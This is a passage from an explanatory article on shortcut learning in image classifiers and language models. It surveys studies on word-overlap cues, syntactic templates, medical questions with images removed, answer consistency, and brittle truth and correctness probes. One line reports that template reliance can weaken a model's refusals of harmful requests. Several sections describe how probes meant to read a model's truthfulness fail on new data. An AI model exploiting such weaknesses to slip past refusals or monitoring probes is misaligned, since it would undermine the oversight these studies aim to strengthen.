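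Terra Incognita's photographs could be used for a test of this kind. If two cameras both photographed coyotes and bobcats, a researcher could train a network on mostly coyotes from one camera and mostly bobcats from the other, then test it with the proportions reversed. The cameras, backgrounds and animals would all be familiar, and only the link between place and species would change. As a control, another network could be trained on equal numbers of both animals from each camera, as in the balanced group of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiment. If only the first network's accuracy fell, it must have been using the location.

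## Language models that answer from sentence patterns

A language model can use the form of a question as a shortcut, much as a camera-trap classifier can use the location. If questions of a certain form are nearly always about geography in the training data, the form alone predicts the kind of answer. The model may then give a geographical answer to a question of the same form about something else.

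### Word overlap in inference tasks

An early example came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first often follows from it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set, HANS, that includes pairs where this pattern fails. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share every word, but neither follows from the other. Models that did well on the ordinary test often got such pairs wrong.

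In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) studied the same shortcut in two newer but small models. Singh selected training pairs so that word overlap gave the right label in 99% of them. Llama 3.2 1B then scored 95.8% on test pairs where overlap gave the right label, and 81.1% on a balanced set where overlap did not predict the label. A model that used only overlap would score about 50% on the balanced set, so Llama had also learned something about meaning.

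A cruder cue lowered accuracy more. Singh put negative film reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case, again for 99% of the training examples. After training on these, Llama classified 49.0% of unaltered reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 93.2% after training without the cue.

### Templates and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a less visible cue, the syntactic template, which is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

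A template t can become a shortcut for a subject area d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. Bayes' theorem shows how much it then reveals about the subject:

P(d | t) = P(d) × P(t | d) / P(t)

Suppose 5% of training questions are about geography, and a template occurs in 40% of those but in only 2.5% of all questions. A question with that template then has an 80% chance of being about geography (0.05 × 0.40 / 0.025 = 0.80).

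Such links arise easily when developers train a model to follow instructions. FlanV2, a widely used collection of instructions, consists of examples from existing datasets inserted into a fixed set of templates. Each dataset has its own templates, so the form of a prompt can reveal which task it belongs to.

To control the link between sentence pattern and kind of fact, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book. They gave each of 17 kinds of fact its own template and kept the wording vague, so a place might have "a fundamental association with" its country. They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples.

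In the test, the models completed facts written in either the usual template or one from another subject area. For example, a fact about which country a place is in might be written in the template for genres. The team also varied the words within each template. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest models, which have 1 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

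| Wording | 1B, usual template | 1B, other template | 13B, usual template | 13B, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with another structure | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

When prompts kept the training wording but used a template from another subject area, accuracy fell by about half. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell similarly, from 92% to 51%. Within the usual template, substituting antonyms changed the prompt's meaning but had almost no effect.

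Some of this drop is unavoidable because the wording is vague. A prompt worded only as an association between two things doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so the template is one of the few clues to which is correct. The experiment shows that models can learn to use templates this way, but not that they would follow a template when it conflicts with a clear question.

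The models also needed more than the sequence of parts of speech. When random words filled the same grammatical slots, accuracy was 24% or lower, even for the usual template. The models may have relied partly on familiar vocabulary, since synonyms and antonyms are closer to the original words than random words are.

Shaib and colleagues then tested models they hadn't trained, using tasks from FlanV2. They couldn't tell which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

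This sorting would produce a gap even without a shortcut. If a template is confusing, a model will probably fail with both the original wording and the synonyms, and the method will count the template as unfamiliar. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models.

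They also found that reliance on templates can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Researchers can count how many Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land, but they can't make a similar count for a large language model, because its training data may include nearly everything on the public web and its developer may not publish a list of its contents. A question that seems new may have a close copy in that data, just as web images already included the drawings and distortions meant to test image models. Lower accuracy on a new set of questions may also mean only that the questions are harder.

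Researchers therefore need to make a controlled change. They can plant a correlation in the training data, or alter one property of a question and compare the answers.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people, whose details couldn't have appeared in earlier text. Each profile had six attributes, such as birth city and employer. To plant a correlation, they had a person's surname determine an attribute with probability ρ and otherwise chose the attribute at random. As ρ increased, models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data and were less likely to say "I don't know" when asked about people who weren't in it. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

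When ρ is 0.9, guessing from the surname is right at least 90% of the time, which statistically justifies a model's confidence. But the model will be just as confident about people who don't fit the pattern.

### Medical questions with the images removed

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, changed the questions instead. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short text with one or more medical images.

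Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. High accuracy without images doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because a description of the patient's symptoms may be enough for a diagnosis. The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. They also reordered the answer options or replaced some of the wrong ones with options from other questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy. Guessing would give 20%.

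| Change to the options | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two wrong options replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

GPT-5 did much better than chance on questions it shouldn't have been able to answer without the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same, at 37.1%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response.

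The last row suggests that GPT-5's advantage came from the original set of options. When all four wrong options were replaced, its accuracy fell to chance, even though the text and the correct answer were still there. The model may have recognised the original set from its training data, or picked up regularities in how question writers choose wrong answers. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The effect of reordering is less certain, since it amounts to 10 of the 175 questions and one of the other models showed no change.

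In another test, the team took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to learned associations between images and answers. But GPT-5 still answered correctly for about half of the new images, whereas a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero. The team acknowledges that some of the other new images may have been harder to read than the originals.

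The researchers also asked three clinicians to rate several medical benchmarks on ten aspects, such as how many steps of reasoning a question takes and whether the text alone is enough to answer it. They rated the NEJM questions as demanding in both reasoning and image reading. The JAMA questions needed considerable reasoning but could mostly be answered from the text, which explains why removing the images made little difference. VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, depended on the images but needed little reasoning, and OmniMedVQA needed little of either. Similar scores on these benchmarks can therefore reflect different abilities.

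### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models in the medical tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Those in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

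Each model answered every question six times. The team then calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct for every question in a family. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the score for the family is

the product of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4) over its four questions,

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. This is a strict measure. A single wrong answer out of six reduces a question's contribution from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

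The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%.

Much of this difference comes from how the scores are calculated. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, spread over different families, it would pass about 89% of families. The actual average is much closer to 89%, so the best models mostly fail on the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got all four tries right on 97.5% of questions.

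Models also usually failed on only one version of a question. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four versions. Different models often failed on the same version. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which suggests that something about it made it harder.

Another model classified 73% of the wrong answers as misreadings of an image, so most of the errors don't look like reliance on sentence patterns. In about 8%, the tested model gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle despite a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are the closest parallel to answering from a template.

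The scores don't measure reliability on everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the team didn't test whether they were consistent across versions.

### Robustness and mastery of a task

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become robust to rewording as they master a task. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset under 24 conditions, which combined paraphrases, added random characters, and varying numbers of worked examples and levels of output randomness. They counted an answer as robust only if it was the same under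 all 24 conditions.

Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, between 81% and 94% of answers were robust. If errors had been randomly distributed, the figure would have been 33% to 54%.

The results in *Humanity's First Exam* fit this pattern. The weakest model scored 68.7% on a single try and 18.6% on the family measure, while the strongest scored 97.8% and 92.4%. The two papers differ mainly in their recommendations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve along with accuracy. Kelly and colleagues want accuracy and consistency measured separately, because small differences in accuracy can hide large differences in consistency. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points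 behind on the family measure.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by about one point in accuracy, but 78% of the larger model's answers were robust, compared with 56% of the smaller one's. A developer who needs consistent answers would therefore have to measure consistency as well as accuracy.

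More importantly, neither study tests what happens when a shortcut stops working. A model that judges inference pairs by word overlap will give the same answer to every rewording that preserves the overlap, so it can be perfectly consistent and still fail on HANS.

### Dimension in text and in activations

The arguments about input dimension apply only partly to text. A review can be represented by about as many numbers as a photograph, but an attacker has far less freedom to change them, because swapping a token replaces all its numbers at once with those of another token. Weak features can still add up, since many words may each weakly predict a label, and a new topic or author can change many of these words together.

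Activations are closer to images because they can vary continuously and have thousands of dimensions. Researchers often train small classifiers, called probes, to read information from them, such as whether a statement is true. An outsider can normally change a model's activations only by changing its input, so attacks that make tiny changes directly to the activations are less of a concern. But a probe can still learn correlations that hold only in its training data.

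*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) tests how well probes transfer to new data, using 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages. The probes predict each writer's level on a standard European scale from the activations of seven language models. The paper measures agreement with the official levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

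The probes averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the collections used in training and 0.379 on collections left out of training. A simple classifier that used only the length of essays, sentences and words scored 0.446 and 0.336, respectively. The activations therefore gave a clear advantage on familiar collections but very little on new ones.

The collections contain essays at different levels, which makes shortcuts likely. All but two of the 806 Italian essays are at or below the intermediate level B1, while all but one of the 488 essays in an English collection are at B1 or above. A probe can improve its predictions by recognising the collection, just as the X-ray classifiers could by recognising the hospital. Some of the drop may come from pooling, as with the X-rays, because only the test on familiar essays combined the collections. Differences in how levels were assigned across the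 collections could also have contributed to the drop.

Three of the language models share a design but differ in the dimension of their activations, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of dimension. The table shows scores for two kinds of linear probe, averaged over the layers tested.

| Size of activations | Linear regression, familiar | Linear regression, new | Logistic regression, familiar | Logistic regression, new |
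|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.624 | 0.401 | 0.626 | 0.363 |
| 2,560 | 0.630 | 0.323 | 0.659 | 0.381 |
| 4,096 | 0.531 | 0.248 | 0.683 | 0.372 |

Linear regression transferred worse as the activations gained dimensions, as one might expect if the extra dimensions offered more correlations that were accidental or specific to one collection. Logistic regression, which treats the levels as separate classes, transferred about equally well at every size, so more dimensions don't always make a probe more brittle. The comparison is imperfect because the models with larger activations are also larger and more capable overall.

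Probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct are also less accurate on data unlike their training set. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the better probes scored 0.63 on data like its training set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When trained on a single dataset from a different task, it scored 0.32. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no probe, scored 0.57. New linear probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but they related to it differently.

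*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes on a model's early layers that separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but on negated versions of the same statements ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that published truth probes transfer much better than classifiers that use only the wording of the statements.

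Using fewer dimensions doesn't solve the problem by itself. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on probes that used only five. After training on one set of questions, they scored below chance on another (AUC 0.18 to 0.47), although a probe trained on the second set reached 0.99. The five dimensions still have to be chosen from thousands, so using so few doesn't remove every effect of high dimensionality. Training on three datasets together helped more. For one model, Qwen2 7B, it raised the AUC on two new datasets by 31 and 28 percentage points, probably because a direction that works for only one dataset is less useful when the probe has to fit all three.
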